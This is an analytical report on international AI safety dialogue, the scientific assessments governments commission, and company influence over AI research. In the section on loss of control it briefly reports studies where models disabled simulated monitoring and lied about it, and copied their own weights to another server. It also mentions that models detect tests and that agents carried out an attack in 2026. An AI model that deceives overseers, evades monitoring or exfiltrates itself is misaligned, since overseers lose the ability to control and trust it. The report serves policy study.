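American critics fear that China will talk about safety while it catches up, and learn useful things from the talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials respond that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress, risks and weaknesses. This argument may persuade a sceptical senator, but it is a bad one to use in front of the Chinese delegation because it confirms that the Americans are there to gather information.

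Bessent gave a better reply when he said that a rule on human involvement in military operations has "nothing to do with competition". Some measures help both sides, whoever is ahead. A warning that an AI agent has escaped and is attacking foreign networks helps the country that receives it and keeps the sender from being mistaken for the attacker. Exchanging information about the threats in the London statement also helps both sides, as long as it covers defences and not methods of attack.

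That reply does not work for a slowdown, where one side really could gain by cheating. How good verification would have to be depends on how much a government thinks it would win. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state values joint restraint at 3 and an open race at 1. If it races in secret while the other side holds back, it gets 4. If the other side detects this with probability d and starts racing again, the cheater can expect

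4(1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

This is less than 3 once d is above one third, so even fairly poor verification would make cheating not worthwhile. But if the state values a secret lead at 10, the expected value is 10 − 9d, and the other side would have to catch cheating more than 78% of the time to deter it. A government has little reason to value winning that highly if it expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control, but strong reason if it expects to control it. No inspection system for AI yet has a known detection rate.

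## Scientific assessments commissioned by governments

Governments have commissioned several scientific assessments of AI since 2023, partly because most governments lack the staff to judge scientists' rival claims themselves. Scientists who write an assessment have to review the published evidence on a question, judge how strong it is and report where experts disagree. They should present the sceptical case even if no sceptic helped them. Scientists who sign a statement only have to agree with its text, which leaves out the views of sceptics who refuse to sign.

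### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

The most detailed assessment is the International AI Safety Report. It began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments present asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. The British government commissioned the work, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026.

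Bengio leads a team of more than 30 writers, who send early drafts to specialists in each subject and then circulate a combined draft much more widely. An Expert Advisory Panel, with one representative each from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, reads the combined draft. Twenty-four senior advisers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, also read it, along with about 30 civil-society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

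The writers decide which comments to accept. Because the panel gives only technical feedback, a government's nominee can argue against a sentence but can't remove it. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

The writers also choose their own sources. As Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, they look for originality, impact, and openness about methods and opposing views, and don't require peer review. This lets them use the preprints in which much AI safety research appears, but it also makes the result depend more on their judgment.

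### How the writers handled loss of control

Loss of control is hard for any assessment to cover because experts disagree so widely about it. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They report that some experts find outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

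The assessments break the dispute into three conditions. AI systems would need abilities that let them undermine human control and a tendency to use those abilities to do so, and people would have to deploy them where they could do serious harm.

Most of the evidence concerns the first condition. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated monitoring and later made false statements about it. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and agents lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control, and that nobody can yet tell whether today's abilities and tendencies will develop into such a risk.

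This is much more useful than the one-sentence extinction statement, because readers can see which evidence would matter to whom. For instance, leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which should concern anyone who relies on monitoring.

The treatment of dissent is weaker. The section on loss of control refers to "some experts" and "others" with numbered references, but without naming them in the text or indicating how many people hold each opinion. Bengio and colleagues use the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of AI capabilities elsewhere, but this section contains no probabilities. Survey results like those of AI Impacts would have helped, despite their faults.

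In their summary, they call loss of control a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". A sceptic who has reasons for thinking it implausible would call the likelihood low rather than uncertain, so this compromise is also slightly closer to the position of people who are worried or undecided.

### What happens when governments approve the text

The usual model for such work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988 and which has since produced six large assessments. Governments and organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau of experts selects the authors by expertise, region, gender and discipline. The authors discuss disputed points until they reach agreement, without voting. They express remaining uncertainty in standard terms with defined probabilities, so "very likely" means at least 90%.

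Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line. Bommasani explains that they can edit any line, but the scientists can veto a change that misrepresents the science. Once governments have approved the summary, they are not supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations, and ministers can't easily dismiss text that their own delegations accepted.

The drawback is that governments can remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014 they deleted charts of emissions by country income group from a summary, although the charts stayed in the full report. Scientists' power to veto false additions doesn't prevent such deletions.

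The writers on AI avoid this problem because no government approves their text, but that also means no government has to stand by it. Line-by-line approval would also be slow and difficult while the United States and China treat AI as a contest. A sentence on the risks of freely downloadable models, which Chinese companies release in large numbers, could take days to negotiate.

### Why the report recommends no policies

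The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and Bengio and colleagues follow the same rule. Evidence about a risk doesn't determine how much economic growth a government should give up to reduce it. Leaving out recommendations also lets governments that disagree about regulation use the same text. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, told China Daily that policymakers should try to understand the situation better, whatever their position on policy.

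Bengio and colleagues describe the choice of when to act as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. For loss of control, they point out that keeping AI out of critical settings gives up some of its benefits, while allowing it widely may increase the danger. They don't say which mistake is worse.

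It is hard to avoid giving advice entirely. They also write that managing loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation", which a reader could fairly take as advice to start preparing.

The choice of topics also affects policy. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition is limited to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, though it also deals with jobs and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues explain that uncertainty is greatest in these areas and that a new UN panel covers the wider effects. This division is sensible but largely follows the existing split between AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics researchers now have less reason to contribute to the safety report, and officials who read only that report will learn little about discrimination.

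### Who backed each edition

Thirty countries nominated panel members for the first edition, and 29 did so for the second. China, Britain and India nominated members both times, but the United States did so only for the first. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or the United States was withdrawing from international projects in general.

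A government that backs the report by nominating a panel member doesn't thereby endorse the findings, and according to a disclaimer, the text need not represent the views of any government that supported it. Scientists at Stanford, MIT and other American universities still helped to write the second edition, and the leading American companies reviewed it, so the report lost little expertise when the United States withdrew its backing. The political effect may be larger, because American officials can now more easily treat the report as other countries' work, and most of the companies it concerns are in the United States.

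### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government invited scientists, companies and officials to agree on which research would make AI safer, without asking them to agree on how dangerous AI is. The Singapore Conference on AI's landing page for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the 2025 text as a "living document" that builds on the International AI Safety Report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) updated it after a second meeting.

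| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Contributors | About 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Research areas | Assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release | The same three, plus society's ability to withstand failures and misuse |
| Separate report on AI agents | No | Yes, with ten principles, such as giving agents the fewest permissions they need and keeping them interruptible |

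The fourth research area, which assumes that prevention is not enough, includes faster repair of software vulnerabilities, better incident reporting and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The new edition also puts more emphasis on models that can recognise tests and on the companies' growing use of AI to oversee other AI.

Contributors to the 2026 edition have very different aims. They include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as staff of the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which campaign against the development of superintelligence. Staff of government bodies from Singapore, China, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea also contributed, but no US government employee is listed.

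Such a group can agree because research is useful at almost any estimate of the risk. A sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned researcher who puts it at 25% can both want a safety test that still works when a model knows it is being tested, since the sceptic expects the test to show that there is little to fear. Casper and Mindermann add that countries and companies can share most safety research without losing much competitive advantage.

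The sceptic and the concerned researcher would disagree again as soon as they had to divide a budget. The sceptic might spend most of it on fraud and cyberattacks, and the concerned researcher on loss of control. A shared list of worthwhile projects can't settle that disagreement, but it can help a funder who has already decided which risks matter.

Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use those methods. If so, their own agenda is less valuable, because the most urgent gap may be in rules and accountability, on which the contributors did not seek a consensus.

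### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader subject and a more formal selection process. After an open call, the Secretary-General proposed 40 members and the General Assembly appointed them, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* notes that they serve for three years, independently of any government, institution or company. They come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Bengio chairs this panel too, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

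The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subject areas, which include the economy, the environment, human rights, democracy and child safety. The panel therefore covers much of what the International AI Safety Report has dropped. It also examines who controls AI. According to The National, it found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

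Ressa told reporters that the panel had included a finding only if it had broad scientific support. The effect is visible in the findings on control. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

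Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control. The UN findings sound more alarming but don't contradict this, because a method can be missing before anyone needs it. The findings also include no probabilities. Yann LeCun, who expects future designs to be controllable, could still accept that nobody has guaranteed this for present ones.

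The panel is less strict than the International AI Safety Report about avoiding policy recommendations. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, but also quotes its finding that the world needs stronger independent evaluation, international cooperation and common standards. That finding is a recommendation, even if many governments would agree with it in general terms.

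### The proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and member of the International AI Safety Report's writing group, thinks the report does an excellent job of collecting evidence and pointing out where scientists already agree, but that nobody organises the work of reaching new agreement. He wrote this before the UN panel existed. In a later footnote he leaves the panel's role open, partly because of remarks President Trump made at the UN in September 2025.

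Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference, to take on the task. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and he argues that no other meeting can bring so many AI scientists together or speak for them with as much authority. He considers government summits too political for this. As vice-president, Kamala Harris spoke about the full range of AI risks at the 2023 summit, he notes, while her successor, J.D. Vance, told the 2025 summit that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

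He proposes starting with cheap trials. A standing group would work on consensus year-round, and a special track would invite papers that compare conflicting evidence or survey scientists' opinions. NeurIPS would also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the conference. These surveys would be valuable in themselves if NeurIPS questioned the same people both times and included some who did not attend.

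Suggested topics include which tests of AI systems are sound enough for laws to rely on and how to decide which models a law should cover. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in training. Some researchers support such thresholds, others think they are a poor guide to risk, and a third group would use them only alongside other measures. Scientists could make progress on this disagreement by comparing how well each measure predicts dangerous abilities and how much it costs to apply.

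Bommasani expects many researchers to object that policy is outside NeurIPS's remit. He answers that the conference already accepts papers on the subject, and that he has chosen questions that depend more on expertise than ideology. He expects others to object that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely, and that people can agree on how to measure something before they agree on the result. For example, the first International AI Safety Report found broad agreement that people should judge an openly released model by the *additional* risk it creates, though experts dispute how large that risk is.

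His answers are good on questions like thresholds but less convincing on the likelihood of catastrophe, where researchers also disagree about what would count as evidence. He also thinks NeurIPS can manage its dependence on industry much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a rule that keeps one reviewer away from one paper helps little when companies employ many attendees and help finance the whole event.

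### Do the same people write everything?

Bengio, who warns publicly of catastrophe, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. He founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with three others, who also sit on that committee. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Singapore text, also worked on the 2026 safety report. Because of this overlap, ministers should not count the same warning in all three documents as three independent opinions.

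The best reply is the safety report's list of contributors, which covers a much wider range of opinion than that of the 22-author paper on an intelligence explosion. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, both regard AI as a normal technology. Thomas Dietterich, another adviser, refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because of its assumptions. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another writer, has studied the gap between AI safety and AI ethics.

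Bengio also tries to keep his roles separate. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he told Transformer that reaching an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. He was speaking as a researcher, not as chair, and the text he oversaw contains no such argument.

These safeguards help, but LeCun and Andrew Ng, the best-known sceptics, are not on the list. Advisers' comments also may not change the draft, and because the published text is collective, readers can't tell what Narayanan objected to or whether his objections changed it. It would help if sceptics wrote the paragraphs explaining why they find loss of control implausible. At the least, they could confirm publicly that the report summarises their position fairly. The report's writers could offer the same role to experts who think it understates the risk.

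### Does consensus weaken the findings?

Critics of the IPCC have long argued that seeking agreement leads it to favour outcomes that scientists can quantify and to play down extreme possibilities. The usual example is its 2007 projection of sea-level rise, which left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because scientists could not yet model it, so the top of the published range was not the worst case. Bommasani acknowledges this criticism and notes that AI experts disagree most about such extreme risks.

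The UN panel is the most exposed to the problem because of its rule on broad support. The International AI Safety Report is less exposed because its writers can describe a possibility that many of their colleagues reject, and it has a long section on loss of control. But it contrasts the views of "some experts" with those of "others" without giving numbers, which may make a small minority look like half of the field, or half of the field look like a small minority.

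Publishing the spread of expert estimates would deal with both problems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three quarters of experts put a risk at 1% and the rest at 20%. The panel could truthfully report that there was no consensus, and a government might conclude that it had nothing to act on. From the figures, it would know that most experts thought the risk small, a substantial group did not, and the average was almost 6%. The estimates might all be poor, as those in the AI Impacts survey may be, but the government could see what the experts disagreed about.

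### Reports that age before publication

Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025. If the next edition also appears in February, their newest evidence will be 14 months old by then. If the length of tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every seven months, the rate they cite, it will have quadrupled over that period. If it doubles every three months, the rate Chan and colleagues used in their paper on an intelligence explosion, it will have grown about 25-fold.

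The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 has already made part of the February text out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not yet operate on their own for long periods, and that models trying to get round oversight typically failed in basic ways or were caught. The attack was not a loss of control as they define it, since regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly, but it would still have surprised an official who had relied on their text.

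The organisers have responded by publishing more often. Bengio's team issued an update in October 2025, and Transformer reports that the team thought a single annual report could no longer keep up. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the UN panel plans short briefs on fast-moving subjects before its next annual report, which is meant to inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The IPCC, by comparison, takes five years or more for each assessment.

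Short updates work well for facts about capabilities, which go out of date fastest. They are less suitable for disputed judgments, because it takes months to collect comments from 29 countries, 18 companies and people who disagree with the writers. A team that publishes within weeks has to skip much of that review and rely more on its own opinion.

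## Company money, employment and control over publication

Scientists who assess AI risk for governments rely partly on evidence that AI companies choose to publish. Companies can also affect a dialogue by paying for research and computing power, employing the researchers, and deciding which papers their staff may release. Most studies of this influence count financial ties, which is much easier than finding out whether those ties changed anyone's conclusions.

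The harder test is to compare the conclusions of authors with and without industry links. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero did this for 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. All the authors were answering the same question from much the same literature, so the industry had either swayed its authors or picked people who already agreed with it. The main studies of AI funding don't make this comparison.

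### Grants

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to find out who had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest possible shares of professors with such funding, depending on how many of those whose funding is unknown received it.

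| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The share is the same among professors who write about ethics as among AI professors in general, so there is no sign in these figures that companies singled out ethicists. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted doctoral funding and past jobs, they found company ties for 32 of the 33 ethics professors whose history they could establish (97%). But under this measure, an internship twenty years ago counts the same as a current grant.

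The study shows financial ties at only four elite universities, and it doesn't show that those ties influenced research. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that companies intend to distort research. They argue that funding can distort research without such intent, because applicants adapt their questions to what a funder regards as a sensible problem.

Abdalla and Abdalla's evidence on events is more directly about dialogue. All but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at the NeurIPS conference from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company. The exception was about finance and featured the heads of AI at four big banks. A company can therefore affect a discussion without telling anyone what to say. They also cite a report that Google planned a conference on competition policy and invited a "token Google critic" to make it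 look balanced. An observer who only counted the positions represented there would have recorded a real disagreement.

Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to bring companies and civil society together. The human rights organisation Access Now later left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes.

The best recent evidence that money affects which questions scientists study comes from research on social media, not AI. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched 295 articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and their sister journals for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or written a paper with their staff. They found such a tie for 49% of the articles, but readers could see one in only 20%.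 Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journals' rules covered.

Ties to companies were more common than expected in articles about why people share misinformation, and rare in articles about how the platforms themselves work. That pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or supported researchers who already had those interests, but such support alone would be enough to skew a field. Suppose 50 researchers study product design and 50 study users' mistakes, and each publishes one paper a year. If a company funds only the second group and doubles its output, two thirds of the papers will be about users' mistakes, even if no researcher changes their opinion.

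Organisers who invite the most prominent scientists may make this worse. In the same study, 21% of all authors had a tie to industry, compared with more than half of those with three or more of these articles and almost all of those with six or more. A guest list based on reputation would therefore contain few independent researchers.

### Computing power

Universities can't afford many of the experiments that matter in disputes about advanced AI. Eastwood's article *Study*, on the website of MIT's business school, summarises a 2023 Science paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They found that 96% of the largest AI models came from industry, and industry's models were on average 29 times larger than universities'. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four specialised chips at a time, and 85%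 of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

A lack of resources limits what academics can check. Thompson explains that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model to compare it with, which takes resources. A professor at a workshop can ask whether a safety method would still work on a much larger model, but often only the company's employees can find out.

Universities still do much of the research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers on large general-purpose models from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies.

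Companies also provide academics with computing power, often as credits for their own services. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite AI models. Papers whose authors acknowledged credits from a company were less likely to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Outsiders can't rerun an experiment on a closed model once the company changes or withdraws it.

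The finding is an association, and it weakened in one of the study's checks. The credits may steer researchers towards closed models, but researchers who have already chosen a closed model have the most reason to apply for credits. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or time on research supercomputers used open models more often, so the form of the support may matter as well as its source.

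Company-funded papers also get more attention. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), which covers 49,811 papers from ten conferences, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with no acknowledged funding. This may be because companies fund better work, or work that produces widely used software. Papers in every group disproportionately cited others in the same group, but this tendency was weakest among company-funded papers, so the results don't support the claim in the study's full title that these papers are more insular. The correlation between funding and citations was 0.133, which means funding explains less than 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and Ruas report.

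### Salaries and shares

Ahmed and his co-authors report that about 70% of people with a new doctorate in AI now take jobs in industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found that 27.65% of papers on natural language processing from 2000 to 2024 had at least one industry author, and that the share was more than a third in 2024. They call every such paper a conflict of interest, but their method shows only who took part, not whether the results were biased.

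Employment affects a dialogue more directly than a grant does, because an employee who speaks out can lose her income, her access to the systems she studies and, at some companies, shares worth more than her salary. It also affects who takes part, because researchers who find a company's work unacceptable are less likely to join it and more likely to leave. The employees at a workshop are therefore mostly people who have decided that their company's work is acceptable.

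In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of "AI 2027", refused, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

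A threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. Until the terms became public, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee kept quiet at a conference because she had signed them or because she had no complaints.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

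Employers can also use noncompete rules to make it harder for researchers to leave. *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (TechRepublic, 2025) reports that some Google DeepMind employees who leave are barred from working elsewhere in the industry for up to a year. Google says its contracts are standard. They don't forbid criticism, but a researcher who resigns in protest may have to spend a year out of a fast-changing field.

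A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars the largest AI developers from punishing staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. The law provides part of what the letter asked for, but it doesn't protect a researcher who tells a room of academics that she thinks her employer's safety tests are poor.

### Evidence that stays inside companies

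Employees may know facts that would settle part of a dispute but be unable to share them. One example is company data bearing on Chan and colleagues' crux about computing power for experiments. The Chatham House Rule does little to help employees share such evidence, because it doesn't release them from confidentiality agreements.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. The companies concentrated on making models behave as intended and testing them before release, and left ethics and bias almost entirely to the universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

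Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect and attribute it partly to commercial incentives. But the universities' share was only 6%, so most of the neglect is common to companies and universities. The companies also devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for the universities. The study identified topics by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which can miss relevant work.

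Its argument for outside access to company data is more convincing. Companies hold the records of how millions of people use their systems, where the systems fail and what people complain about. Detailed records could be used against the companies in court, which gives them a reason to keep the records private. A psychologist who suspects that a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent over several months can hardly test this without company data. Strauss and colleagues propose that verified academics get limited samples, that accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and that regulators can demand the rest. In exchange, companies would get some protection from liability.

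Promises to publish are a weaker remedy. Google had promised at an international summit to report on the safety of its most advanced models. In 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" and published a six-page summary three weeks later. Until then, experts who wanted to dispute its safety claims had no published report to examine. Fortune (2025) reports that British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that the summary gave no substantive detail about outside tests. Google would not confirm whether Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part in testing, but said it stood by its testing and reporting.

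### Who approves the paper

Companies can also stop their own researchers from publishing. The best-known dispute is about the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, wrote with colleagues inside and outside the company. In late 2020 Google told the authors to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names.

MIT Technology Review (2020) reports that Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". According to Dean, Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, which the company was unwilling to do. VentureBeat quotes him as saying "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google", but Gebru says Google fired her.

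Dean gave two reasons for rejecting the paper. According to Fortune (2020), he said it ignored research showing that engineers had at least partly mitigated some of the problems it described. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he also complained that the authors had shared it one day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks. Both complaints are ordinary, but missing references are usually fixed by adding them.

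The paper later passed peer review and appeared at the 2021 FAccT conference, which suggests it was at least worth discussing. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* notes that one of its authors is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". This was Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, whom Google fired in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Neither woman still worked at Google when they criticised the pause letter in 2023.

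Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents showing that Google required researchers to consult its policy and public relations teams on certain topics, and told some to "strike a positive tone". The documents are better evidence of influence than any count of grants because they concern the wording of papers.

Google DeepMind tightened its own publication rules a few years later. The Financial Times interviewed seven current and former staff scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's report that generative AI papers the company considers "strategic" now face a six-month embargo, and that authors often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding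 AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company held back work that made Google's models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

According to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that the changes keep researchers from wasting effort on work they can't publish, and that it still releases hundreds of papers a year. Both sides may be right, since a company can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that would matter most in a dispute. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of papers DeepMind published fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They think the drop may reflect secrecy, but also the company's move from pure research to building Gemini.

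A six-month delay is long in this field. If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle keeps doubling every seven months, outsiders who rely on embargoed papers are discussing systems that can handle tasks only about 55% as long as current systems can.

In the most recent case, Wired reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic damage AI might do. The economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI that September, and his parting message to colleagues described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied internally that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems. OpenAI also pointed out that it had hired its first chief economist and expanded its economic research.

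The evidence in these cases is mainly statements by employees and companies, who each have an interest in the outcome. Every published paper may be accurate and the overall picture still wrong, because outsiders can't count the papers that were never published. Companies could reduce the suspicion with little effort by publishing how many papers they refuse to release each year and why, and by letting an outside panel read a sample of them.

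### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers in 1954, promising to cooperate with people who protect public health. The industry then set up a body that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on academic research, much of it good but most of it unrelated to the effects of smoking. Lawyers often decided what to fund. They refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive, but supported research into whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer.

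Oil companies offer a similar precedent. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly emphasised doubt.

The comparison helps explain how a funder can bias a field by choosing among honest researchers. Google itself has treated funding as a reason to doubt published work. It questioned a campaign group's criticism of the company because the group took money from Oracle, a competitor.

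But tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement. Researchers also have no past losses of control over superintelligent AI to count, as doctors counted cancers among smokers, so companies have no settled result to obscure. The analogy better fits present harms, such as biased decisions, because researchers can measure them and companies have an obvious reason to play them down. Abdalla and Abdalla add that people generally think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that historians know the tobacco industry's motives only because lawsuits exposed its internal documents.

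In one respect, AI researchers depend more on companies than tobacco researchers did. Tobacco researchers could buy cigarettes and study smokers without the industry's help, but anyone studying an unreleased AI model needs its developer's permission.

This dependence also makes it hard to copy the remedy for tobacco funding. Abdalla and Abdalla favour separating academics from commercial funders as far as possible, because readers learn from disclosure only that a problem exists. Separation could work for university grants, but if organisers also excluded company employees from discussions of AI risk, they would lose the people who know most about the newest systems.

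### What universities reward

Academics without a company salary have their own incentives. Hiring committees and conferences reward new results and give much less credit for repeating another researcher's experiment. Working with an opponent takes even longer. The 22 participants in the 2023 forecasting study together spent an estimated 1,200 hours on it, based on the median hours in each group, and the peer-reviewed article appeared two years later. A researcher could have written several papers criticising the other side in that time.

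Preprints make this imbalance worse in some ways. Critics can respond within days, but whoever posts first has an advantage, and a correction months later attracts fewer readers. Companies also benefit because they no longer need a conference to get attention. Gnewuch and Ruas note that Meta released its LLaMA report only as a preprint, and warn that moving away from reviewed venues may mean fewer corrections and retractions.

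Distrust between sectors adds to the problem. One participant in Bo and colleagues' interviews said companies should behave more academically if they want their research to count as rigorous. Another suspected that AI safety researchers have "some prejudice" against traditional academia because they think much of the good work came from elsewhere. A university researcher who repeats a company's experiment may therefore impress neither her department nor the company's researchers.

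The large machine-learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS opened tracks for position papers in 2024 and 2025, respectively. Authors can get academic credit for defending a view about the field without presenting a new experiment, which helps researchers whose subject falls between technical work and policy. ICML also asks authors to discuss alternative views.

It does little for dialogue, however, because authors choose which opponents to answer and summarise the opposing view themselves. The organisers could ask a named opponent to confirm that the summary is fair, or publish a paper with a reply and a joint list of cruxes. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* came close to that format, but it appeared in a magazine, which may count for little in university promotion decisions.

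### Criticism from inside, and tests between rivals

Some employees criticise their companies in public, which suggests that the companies do not control their researchers tightly. Evan Hubinger, for example, was working at Anthropic when he backed Jacob Coxon's accusations against it. Senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic also co-wrote the 22-author paper, in which they ask governments to consider constraints on their own employers.

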